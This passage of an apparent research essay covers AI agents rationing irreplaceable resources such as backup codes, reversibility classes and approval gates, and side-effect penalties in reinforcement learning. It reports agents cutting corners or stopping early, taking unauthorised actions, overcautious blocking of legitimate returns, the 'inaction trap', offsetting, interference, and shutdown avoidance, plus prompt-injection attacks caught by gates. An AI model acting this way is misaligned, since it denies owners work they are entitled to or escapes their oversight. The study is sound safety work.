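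If an agent repeats a call that INTENT has just refused, INTENT treats the call as necessary and allows it, provided the remaining budget covers it. This rule would be dangerous with backup codes, because an agent could use its owner's last code by repeating a refused call.

Liu, Tian and colleagues rejected shadow prices, arguing that the value of one tool call depends on what the other calls return. This is a good argument against pricing each call within a task separately, but a weaker one against charging a whole plan for the units it takes from other tasks.

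The best evidence for pricing across tasks comes from *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, whose method spreads one budget over a stream of tasks. At the tightest budgets, the method solved more than twice as many maths and science questions as the best alternative in the test. It also solved 682 programming problems for 81 cents, while a commercial router in its default mode solved 623 for $22.86. However, the 81 cents cover only the method's test phase.

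The paper also shows that the best choice can switch and then switch back as the number of remaining tasks grows. Suppose one model is usually cheap but occasionally runs up a huge charge, while another costs more but is predictable. With few tasks left, the agent can risk using the first model because a huge charge would leave few tasks undone. With more tasks left, the predictable model may be better. With many left, the predictable model's higher usual cost can leave the agent unable to afford so many tasks that the risky model is better again.

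The value an agent places on each unit of its budget has to change as the budget runs down. *LIMBO* (2026), which also chooses a computing budget for each task in a stream, gives cost a fixed weight, so it would value the last unit the same as the first. Ordinary software can calculate a changing value, and probably should. *ZEBRA* (2026), which divides a budget among the stages of a project, uses a conventional solver for the division, partly because earlier research found that language models do badly on problems of this kind. Even the routing method is given the number of tasks in advance and assigns no value to money left after the last one.

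Training can also teach an agent to ignore how much of its budget is left over. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways to reward an agent that has a budget. Several leave the reward unchanged until the agent exceeds its budget, so a run that uses a tenth of the budget gets the same reward as one that uses all of it. One of these achieved the highest success rate within a given budget more often than any of the others. A reward that deducts for every unit used, starting with the first action, is closer to what an agent needs when its supply must last beyond a single run.

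### Stopping too early

A penalty for each unit used makes an agent stop sooner, which would be a mistake if agents already stop too soon. In the best-known case, the AI company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of context window, the amount of text it can process at once (Fortune, 2025). *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. If so, an accurate countdown might have helped.

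In the June 2026 version of *Task budgets*, Anthropic warns of a similar effect with its own countdown. A model whose budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early. The model may also finish too soon if the developer's program subtracts tokens that the countdown has already counted. Anthropic doesn't say how often either happens. Refusing a task that can't succeed is good budgeting, as long as the agent explains why.

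Liu, Tian and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models keep to a budget only by becoming "overly conservative", but their averages don't clearly support this. With prices in its prompt, GPT-5 nano spent an average of 38.1 credits per task and solved far fewer tasks than under INTENT, where it spent 29.2. Some runs may have stopped early while others overspent, but the averages can't show whether this happened.

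In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a limited budget to turn their own abilities into something cheaper to run. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent ran out of budget before submitting its work, and some agents improved substantially when the researchers let them continue. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often made the opposite mistake and declared its work complete early. The experiment doesn't show that the budget caused this, since a weak model may misjudge when it has finished regardless of its budget.

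The Budget Tracker results are evidence against a general tendency to stop early. With a limit of 70 calls on SWE-bench, the agent with the tracker made slightly more calls than the one without it (55.1 versus 53.6) and solved more problems. To test this directly, researchers could show the same agent different countdowns under the same real limit, then resume the runs that stopped early to find out what further work would have achieved.

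Some systems tell the agent to finish before its budget runs out. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent receives the message "FINISH NOW" once it has used nine-tenths of its allowance. This leaves enough for a proper ending when the allowance is a large number of model calls. But an agent with ten backup codes would receive the message when only one was left, too late for an owner who wants to keep two.

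The harm from stopping early also depends on the resource. An agent that saves a search may give a worse answer, and the search credit may expire unused at the end of the month. An agent that saves a backup code and asks its owner to approve the login may take up a minute of the owner's time. With backup codes, stopping too soon is therefore usually safer than stopping too late, provided the agent reports the task as unfinished.

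## Checking whether an action can be undone

An agent that stops too early can usually resume later. An agent that has sent a payment or used a backup code often can't go back, so it should find out before acting whether anyone could undo the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
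2. The agent can put that state back with the authority it already has, without anyone's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An edit to a private file meets all three conditions if the agent saved a copy first. Posting a public message fails the third, because deleting the message doesn't make its readers forget it. Changing who can access a folder may meet the first condition if a log records who had access before, but it still fails the second if only an administrator can change the access back.

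The paper's experiments suggest a fourth condition, that nobody has built on the change since. In one test, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. In another test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state, so comparing it with the saved state would not have revealed the loss.

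### Five levels, from R0 to R4

A *reversibility class* is a label for whether the effect of an action can be undone, by whom, and how completely. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs restoring | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, unseen by outsiders | Saving a snapshot of code in a local project | Act, then tell the owner |
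| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which may leave a trace after deletion | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

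If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. The classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. An agent can sometimes get an action classed as R1 by saving a copy first, but only if the system confirms that the copy exists before the action goes ahead.

The class doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have been R4 whether the bot gave away 52,000 tokens or 52 million. So Waghmare and Sufi don't offer the classes as a substitute for checking how much harm an action could do or whether the agent has permission.

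Their registry labels 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4, the highest class.

The makers of MCP tools can also attach hints about whether a tool only reads, is destructive or deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. These classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. They were higher for 85 tools and lower for 33, including ten that the registry lists as irreversible and the hints mark as read-only. All 13 R2 tools differed, because no hint can indicate that a further action would make up for the first.

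### Draft labels and a partial review

The 118 differences don't show which side is right, since the registry's labels are drafts that its makers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of these, 75 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches, so the review is hardly an independent check.

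It is still worrying that Sufi put only two tools in R1, although the sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts there. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. If the review is more accurate than the registry, agents that follow the registry would too often make changes without asking.

The same label may also be right on one computer and wrong on another. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor did not come back in any of the three.

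Even a correct R1 label means only that the agent could undo its mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks and had other models continue from just after each one. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of the errors it faced without help and 27% with repair instructions. Often a fix was unavailable or unknown, but even where the researchers had demonstrated one, the best model recovered from only 54% of errors with instructions. So an owner who relies on an agent to undo its own mistakes takes a considerable risk.

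The same study helps show why an agent has to check before it acts. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 runs state by state to find when each error became impossible to fix. They could establish the exact moment in nine cases, and in all nine it was when the agent took the mistaken action. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often a gate based on their classes would interrupt an agent. In 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks, they counted the calls that a gate set to pause at R2 or above would have stopped. The agent encountered instructions planted by an attacker in 949 of the runs, and the researchers could tie 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

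| When the gate asks | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| R2 to R4, web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| R2 to R4, web visits treated as possible leaks | 29 | 1,904 |

The last version looks much better than the others, entirely because of how it treats web visits. Once the agent has read data, the gate raises the class to R4 for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Without that rule, using the classes caught exactly as many attacks as asking before every write, with four fewer requests.

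The classes therefore did not reduce the number of approval requests. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one. Saving copies beforehand removed just one request from the ordinary runs. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so these figures measure interruptions, not harm prevented.

### Four classes, or a search for the way back

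Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, reached a similar classification from a different problem, an owner who changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their four classes determine what the change will cost:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, changed nothing, so they cost nothing to abandon.
- *Reversible* actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse, which is usually cheap.
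- *Compensable* actions have no inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Once the agent has acted, it can't avoid that cost.
- *Irreversible* actions, such as a settled payment, have no affordable remedy, and if one conflicts with the new instructions, the agent can't fully satisfy them.

These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they are useful in practice. An owner who wants flexibility has to change the tools or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task, because even a better model can't unsend an email. When the instructions change, the paper's algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, undoes what it can from that point on and keeps the earlier work. In tests with simulated tools, this matched the quality of starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

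Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure of how flexible a task is:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

The inference that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine harmless tools and one for payments has a ρ of 0.9, but it might pay once in a hundred actions or fifty times. For a consumable, the number of uses matters more than the number of tools.

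The two schemes also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient has read it. The more serious difference for backup codes is that Zhai and colleagues have no equivalent of R3. A used code can be replaced, but often only by the owner, so in a scheme with four classes it is compensable if the owner's help counts and otherwise irreversible.

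*POLAR*, a method by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, looks for an actual way back. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool would undo it and how completely. Before the agent changes anything, the software uses these entries to assemble a sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a partial remedy scores less, and an action that consumes something for good or affects the outside world scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

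score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

If the steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80, so the action goes ahead. One step with a score of 0 would block it.

Kang and colleagues tested six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gain was 0.18, for Llama 3.1 8B at the airline. The largest loss was 0.24, for gpt-oss-120B at the retailer, where POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them. Customers are often entitled to returns, so an irreversible action can still be what the user wants.

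It is also unclear whether the search contributed anything. In a separate airline test, the researchers kept only the exact inverses. The airline had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Refusing nearly every change seems to have helped this weak model about as much as searching for ways to undo them.

### Valves that work once

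The idea of treating irreversible actions differently is much older than language models. *A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive* (Williams and Nayak, 1997) describes Burton, a planner from NASA's Ames Research Center for controlling spacecraft. The paper's example is the main engine of the Cassini probe, which has ordinary valves that can open and close repeatedly and pyro valves that can open or close only once. Firing a pyro valve can permanently cut off part of the propulsion system.

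Burton considers only reversible actions, except for those whose sole effect is to repair a failure. It works out in advance which settings it can reach and then return from. A valve's electronic driver can go from off to on and back, so Burton may switch it. A fired pyro valve can't return to its earlier state, so Burton leaves the decision to fire one to a slower, high-level planner or to human operators. Repairs need an exception because a planner that resets a failed driver can't make it fail again, and has no reason to.

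The rule also makes planning faster. Williams and Nayak show that a planner taking only reversible steps can't reach a dead end, so Burton doesn't have to search ahead and can choose each action in constant time on average. *Exploiting Safety*, a University of Washington course slide about the rule, gives a reason for it that also applies to backup codes: "Irreversible actions expend non-renewable resources."

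*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) divides the work similarly, with a foundation model as the planner. In its example, a power unit at an uncrewed lunar outpost has failed, and the only good replacement module is inside a unit that is still running. Removing that module is irreversible, so the robot needs permission from Earth, and a reply takes about five minutes. The robot sends the request and removes the failed module while it waits. If one of its assumptions turns out to be false, the robot has lost only time.

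### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses the problem mainly through side effects. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) recommends controlling side effects to limit the damage from a model's mistakes in carrying out a task. It also tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants agents to fill in missing details themselves but carefully control their effects on the world.

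The company has updated the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the new version organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

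Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more specific about when to pause. It asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because the moment before one is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Since waiting can take a lot of time, it also suggests that Claude make its choices reversible and keep working in the meantime, much as the lunar robot does.

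General guidance of this kind leaves the model to recognise which actions are destructive. Deleting a database is obviously destructive, but signing in with a backup code looks like an ordinary step, and the damage appears only when the owner later needs the code.

### When looking uses something up

Some checks use up what they test, even though reading seems to be the safest thing an agent can do and most of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are R0. For example, an agent can check whether a backup code still works only by logging in with it, which uses it up. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) raises a related problem for automated laboratories, whose controllers need to know which steps are reversible, which consume scarce material and which change the meaning of later observations.

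Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether models detect when reading information has a downside. In each of 60 short stories, the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can prevent the agent from making the change it needs.

In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head for a parade. The dance succeeds only if the head was on the van when it left on Saturday and the agent sends the troupe to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head. The agent can go back and load it. Before doing so, it can check two records that look useful, a notice naming the gate and a photo of the storage room taken after the van left.

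The best plan is to read the notice, ignore the photo, go back and load the head, which always works. If the agent looks at the photo, there is a 70% chance that it shows the head still in storage. The agent then can't load the head, because that would contradict the photo. Looking therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The agent doesn't need the information in the photo, since loading the head would have worked either way.

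Thirty of the stories contain a harmful record like this photo. Each model played each story 12 times. The table compares the plain rule with a version that put the warning "reading this record can make some changes impossible" under every record, harmful or not.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Success | Read it, with warnings | Success, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
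| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 1% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 70% | 47% |

The best possible policy succeeded in 91% of these games. Without the rule that reading fixes the past, every model except GPT-4o-mini scored 94%, which matched the best possible policy, so the stories themselves were not too hard. With the rule, Sonnet did the worst of these four models, scoring 24 points below the best policy.

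Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule but applied it too late. After reading a record that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it in about two-fifths of such cases, usually while saying that it would fail.

A single warning next to the rule prevented only a third to a half of these three models' harmful reads. Putting the warning under every record prevented most of them, and worked about as well as notes that named exactly what each record would block. In games where the models also needed another record, they still read it at least 95% of the time, so they had not simply stopped reading. Zhang did not test the warning on records that block something but are worth reading anyway, so it might make an agent too cautious with those.

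The stories are artificial, and they make what is lost by looking clearer than most real tasks would. Still, the result suggests putting a warning beside each backup code, or in the tool that enters it, instead of once at the top of a long set of instructions. This may not be enough, because Zhang cites another benchmark in which notes about effects in the tools' documentation made no measurable difference.

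### Why the first code and the last need different treatment

Suppose an agent is about to sign in with a backup code. This action meets the first of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because a list of the unused codes exists. It fails the second because the agent can't make a used code work again, and it fails the third because the service will already have acted on the code by retiring it.

The right class then depends on how the owner could get a replacement. An agent signed in to Google could generate ten new codes. If it had permission to do so and delivered them to the owner, using a code might count as R2. If only the owner may replace the list, using a code is R3, and the suggested policy is to ask every time.

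All ten codes get the same class, whichever one applies. An owner who follows the R3 policy gets ten requests, most of them about codes that hardly matter. If the owner tires of this and approves all backup-code logins in advance, the agent uses the last code as readily as the first. POLAR has the same problem. Its category for actions that irreversibly consume something has a score of zero whether a hundred units remain or one.

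The check therefore needs the remaining stock as an input. For an owner who wants to keep two of ten codes, it could work like this:

| Codes left before the login | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 10 to 3 | R2, with a pre-approved budget of eight codes |
| 2 | R3: ask the owner |
| 1 | R4 if losing the last code could mean losing the account, otherwise R3 |

This is the reserve rule from the airline calculations, expressed as classes. It would need only a modest extension of Waghmare and Sufi's software, which already raises the class of some calls according to what the agent did earlier in the session. But a stock lasts longer than a session, so the count has to be stored where all sessions share it. Otherwise, if an agent used one code in each of ten sessions, every login would be counted as the first.

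The software also has to detect when a code is about to be used. An agent that types a code into a web page uses the same general-purpose browser tools to fill in a search box, so a class attached to "type text" or "click" doesn't distinguish between the two. One solution is to keep the codes out of the agent's reach and provide a separate tool that enters one on request, so that every use is a distinct call with its own class.

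### When a request is worth the interruption

Asking for approval each time is the simplest safeguard, but it takes up people's attention. In the replay, about 85% of the successful ordinary runs would have stopped for approval at least once. An owner who receives that many requests may well start approving them without reading them, including the important ones.

Asking the user first can also lengthen the work. In SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol's successful recoveries took a median of 15 calls when it was instructed to consult the user before a repair, and 11 when it was given only the error's location and generally didn't ask first. The two groups also differed in how much help the model had, so the difference of four calls is only a rough estimate of how many asking adds.

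A request is worth making if

q × s > c

where q is the probability that the owner will refuse, s is what a refusal saves, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a request takes a minute of the owner's time and the owner refuses one in five. A refusal then has to save more than five minutes to justify the requests.

In the earlier example of a disastrous lockout, the last code was worth 50 routine logins and the second-last was worth five. If a routine login is worth two minutes, these codes are worth 100 and ten minutes. Refusing a routine login therefore saves 98 minutes for the last code and eight for the second-last, after subtracting the two minutes lost with the login. Both are above five minutes, so the agent should ask. The other codes are each worth less than a login, so asking about them would waste the owner's time. The agent should therefore ask before using the last two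 of its ten codes, the same reserve as before.

In the request, the agent should state what it plans to do, how many codes will remain and what will happen if the owner refuses. A general sign of agreement isn't enough. One optional setting in POLAR searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and allows the action if it finds one. A "yes" to another question could therefore release a backup code. The researchers have not validated the method, particularly for negations in different languages.

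The owner can decide about the other eight codes once, in advance, so the agent interrupts them once instead of eight times. The agent then needs a record of what the owner authorised, because permission to use the codes for the weekly report does not cover any other use.

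## Penalising lost options during training

Reversibility classes and approval requests restrain an agent from outside, but a developer can also try to train the agent to restrain itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task many times, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more reward. The developer can subtract a *side-effect penalty* from this reward when the agent's actions remove options or change the world beyond the task.

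### Why a task-only reward makes codes free

Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a report and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. Signing in with a backup code takes one step, and waiting for the owner's approval takes three. The agent earns 0.99 by using a code and 0.97 by waiting, so it learns to use a code every time, even when only one is left. The reward doesn't depend on how many codes are left, so the agent in effect gives each code a shadow price of zero.

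*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage at its task. Training can also hide the loss of options. If every practice run starts with a fresh list of ten codes, the agent never experiences a shortage that an earlier run caused.

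Measuring task success doesn't reveal the problem either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and the rate varied 4.7-fold among models with comparable task success. It was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the other traps, so much of the damage probably came from misunderstanding. A penalty for lost options would not correct a misunderstanding, but it might steer the agent towards less harmful mistakes.

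### Three ways to measure a lost option

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state s that the agent has reached with a baseline state s′. At each step the agent receives

reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure of the difference, *relative reachability*, is

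d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states. The paper considers three baselines:

- the *starting state*, in which the agent began
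- *inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start
- *stepwise inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action

In one experiment, a box stood between the agent and its goal on a small grid. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushed it aside. The agent couldn't restore the exact starting position after either push, so a simple penalty for irreversibility was the same for both, and the agent took the shortest route. The relative reachability penalty was larger for the corner push, which put more states out of reach, so the agent took the longer route.

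*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

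The baseline is stepwise inaction, which this paper introduced. In one of its gridworlds, a human paced back and forth on the way to the goal. An agent with only the task reward bumped into the human, and adding the penalty prevented this. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions, so none was designed to protect the human. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five could be enough.

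The *future-tasks method* comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It adds a bonus for still being able to do whatever task comes next:

bonus = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s, s′)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Vᵢ(s, s′) depends on how soon task i could be completed from the agent's state and from the inaction baseline. When actions have deterministic results, it is the smaller of the values from those two starting points. The agent therefore gains nothing from options that would have disappeared without it.

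In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent with no bonus pushed both boxes into positions it couldn't reverse, because that was the fastest way to the coins. An agent with a bonus for being able to return to its starting state did the same, because collecting a coin was also irreversible, so it lost the bonus whatever it did with the boxes. The future-tasks agent took a slower route around the boxes.

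### What ten backup codes would cost

The figures below are new calculations that apply the three papers' formulas to backup codes, which none of the papers covers. The calculations assume that nobody issues new codes and that the future counts as much as the present (γ = 1).

If the states are numbered from 0 to 10 by the codes left, an agent with k codes can reach states k, k − 1 and so on down to 0. Using a code puts one of the 11 states out of reach, so relative reachability with the stepwise baseline gives the same penalty, β/11, for every code. The penalty can be the same in a more detailed model. For example, if each login lets the user put the account into any of N conditions, there are 11N states and each code used puts N of them out of reach, which is again 1/11 of the total. In a cruder model with only two states, "can log in" and "can't", the penalty is zero for each of the first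 nine codes and β/2 for the last.

If the only auxiliary goal in attainable utility preservation is the ability to log in later, worth 1 while any code remains, using any of the first nine codes incurs no penalty and using the tenth incurs a penalty of λ. Random goals unrelated to logging in produce a penalty that rises more gradually as the codes run out. Suppose each goal assigns every state a random value between 0 and 1. With k codes left, the agent can choose the best of k + 1 states, which is worth (k + 1)/(k + 2) on average. Over many such goals, the penalty for using a code is λ/(k + 1)², which is λ/121 for the first code and λ/4 for the last.

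If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the future-tasks method gives a penalty of β/11 for each code used, the same as relative reachability. The designer can instead choose F to match what the owner may need. In the earlier example of a disastrous lockout, suppose the future tasks are the owner's first and second emergency logins, with weights of 10/11 and 1/11, and β is 55 routine logins. The penalty is then 50 logins for using the last code, five for the second-last and zero for the others, which reproduces the reserve of two. With the same β and equally likely goals, the penalty would be five logins for every code, and the agent would not use even one code for a routine login.

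| Measure | First code | Ninth code | Tenth code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (× β) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attainable utility, one goal (× λ) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable utility, random goals (× λ) | 0.008 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Future tasks, equally likely goals (× β) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Future tasks, owner's likely needs (× β) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Shadow price with 20 logins left (in routine logins) | 1.01 | 9.25 | 9.87 |

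The last row uses the earlier example, in which one login in five is urgent and worth ten routine ones. With 100 logins left, the shadow price of the first code is almost 10, but the penalties stay the same however many logins are left, unless the designer updates them.

In the future-tasks method, F is the obvious place for such an update. Krakovna and colleagues also suggested giving each state its own weight in relative reachability, and suitable weights could make the penalty match any chosen set of values. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) includes expected future costs in a robot's planning instead of its reward. In one example, a robot has to move a block out of the way. A planner that considers only the current task puts the block on a spot that the next task needs, while the anticipatory planner carries it a little further.

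### When the owner wants the code used

Some tasks require an agent to use up something it cannot replace, such as a backup code. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalise the loss of options rather than forbid it, so that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The designer then has to find the right weight for the penalty. In their 2020 paper, they chose the highest weight, β, at which the agent still completed its task.

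The right value of the weight β differs from task to task. Suppose a task is worth 1 and relative reachability subtracts β/11 for each code used. The agent will do a task that needs one code if β is below 11, but it will do a task that needs five only if β is below 2.2. A weight low enough for the second task makes the penalty per code less than 0.2, which may be too small to stop the agent from using its last code on the first.

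A penalty that is too heavy stops the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unreachable, so finishing earned a reward of 1 minus a penalty of λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. *RLNVR* (2025) reports a similar failure in a language model. Several penalties for repetitive or empty text added up to more than the reward for good text, and the model kept copying familiar phrases until the developers cut the penalties by 60–75%.

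Outright blocking has a similar drawback. POLAR blocks tool calls that it can't find a way to undo. Kang and colleagues report that the two models that did best on the airline tasks without POLAR scored lower with it in five of their six comparisons. Blocking presumably stops more good actions when the agent is more capable.

### Choosing what to compare with

If the owner uses a code while the agent is working, the starting-state baseline penalises the agent for that loss too, so the agent has a reason to keep the owner away from the list. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They tested for it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt. The inaction baseline removed the incentive, because the human would have eaten the sushi anyway.

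The inaction baseline has its own problem, *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own work to lower its penalty. Suppose an owner asks an agent to stop a forgotten program that signs in with a backup code every Monday. If the agent had done nothing, the codes would have run out, so a measure that penalises gains as well as losses keeps penalising the agent for the codes it saved. After collecting its reward, the agent can lower the penalty by restarting the program. In a gridworld version of this problem, agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break. The inaction baseline also penalises the same loss at every step, so a code used at the start of a 100-step task incurs 100 times the penalty of one used at the end.

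Stepwise inaction penalises each change only once, so the agent has nothing to gain from undoing its work. But it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent itself sets up the Monday program. No code disappears at that moment, so to penalise the setup, the designer has to simulate what happens afterwards with and without the program. Once the program is running, however, doing nothing also uses up the codes, so the agent has no reason to switch it off. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent leaves a door open and the wind knocks over a vase.

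For this reason they recommend comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. That gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself, but it may bring back offsetting. The future-tasks method creates the same incentives as relative reachability when an action always has the same result, and relative reachability did cause offsetting in the vase gridworld when used with discounting and this baseline. The 2020 experiments did not include a rescue task, so they don't show whether the future-tasks method also causes offsetting.

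Designers can also choose whether to penalise gains in options. Turner and colleagues do so because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps more options than one that accepts it, and penalising only losses would not discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. With a stock of codes, however, this oddly penalises an agent for getting the owner to print a new list. A designer could penalise only losses for known stocks, and both gains and losses elsewhere.

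### Why reachability is hard to compute

Relative reachability compares every state with every other. An agent that manages ten separate stocks of ten units each has 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) possible states, and therefore about 7 × 10²⁰ pairs to compare. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure isn't practical for anything more complex than a gridworld. It also requires a simulator to predict what would have happened without the agent, and nobody has one for the websites and inboxes that a language-model agent uses. Attainable utility preservation takes less computation because it requires only one value estimate for each auxiliary goal.

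The future-tasks method ran into the same limit. With three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. An agent that used a small neural network to estimate the values caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. On the two-box puzzle, where the exact version caused none, the agent using the network averaged 0.53.

Researchers have also trained networks to estimate reversibility directly. Kang and colleagues list three approaches:

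- Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) train a second policy to return to the start. Its estimated chance of success shows whether the agent is about to go somewhere it can't reliably leave.
- Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) train a network to judge which of two observations came first. If the order is easy to tell, something has probably changed that rarely changes back.
- Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) estimate the risk that the agent will leave the region from which it can recover.

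These methods could find losses that nobody thought to list. The second could detect that a code had been used because the count fell, provided the agent can see the count. But all three, like the reversibility classes, would treat using the first code the same as using the last. A developer who already knows about a stock can calculate any charge in the table from the number of units left, without a learned measure of reachability.

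### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent training methods for language-model agents mostly keep the penalty but replace the general measure of lost options with rules or a judge. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) combine a reward for the outcome with a penalty for each action that breaks a written rule. They trained a small Qwen3 model on tasks in a real command shell, where the rules covered destructive commands such as deleting a database. The model broke 0.66 rules per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on outcomes alone. It also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it did not break fewer rules just by doing less.

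Both models completed only about a tenth of the shell tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success rate. On simpler simulated tasks, success stayed high and violations fell almost to zero. When Li and Shi trained with the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the *inaction trap*, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

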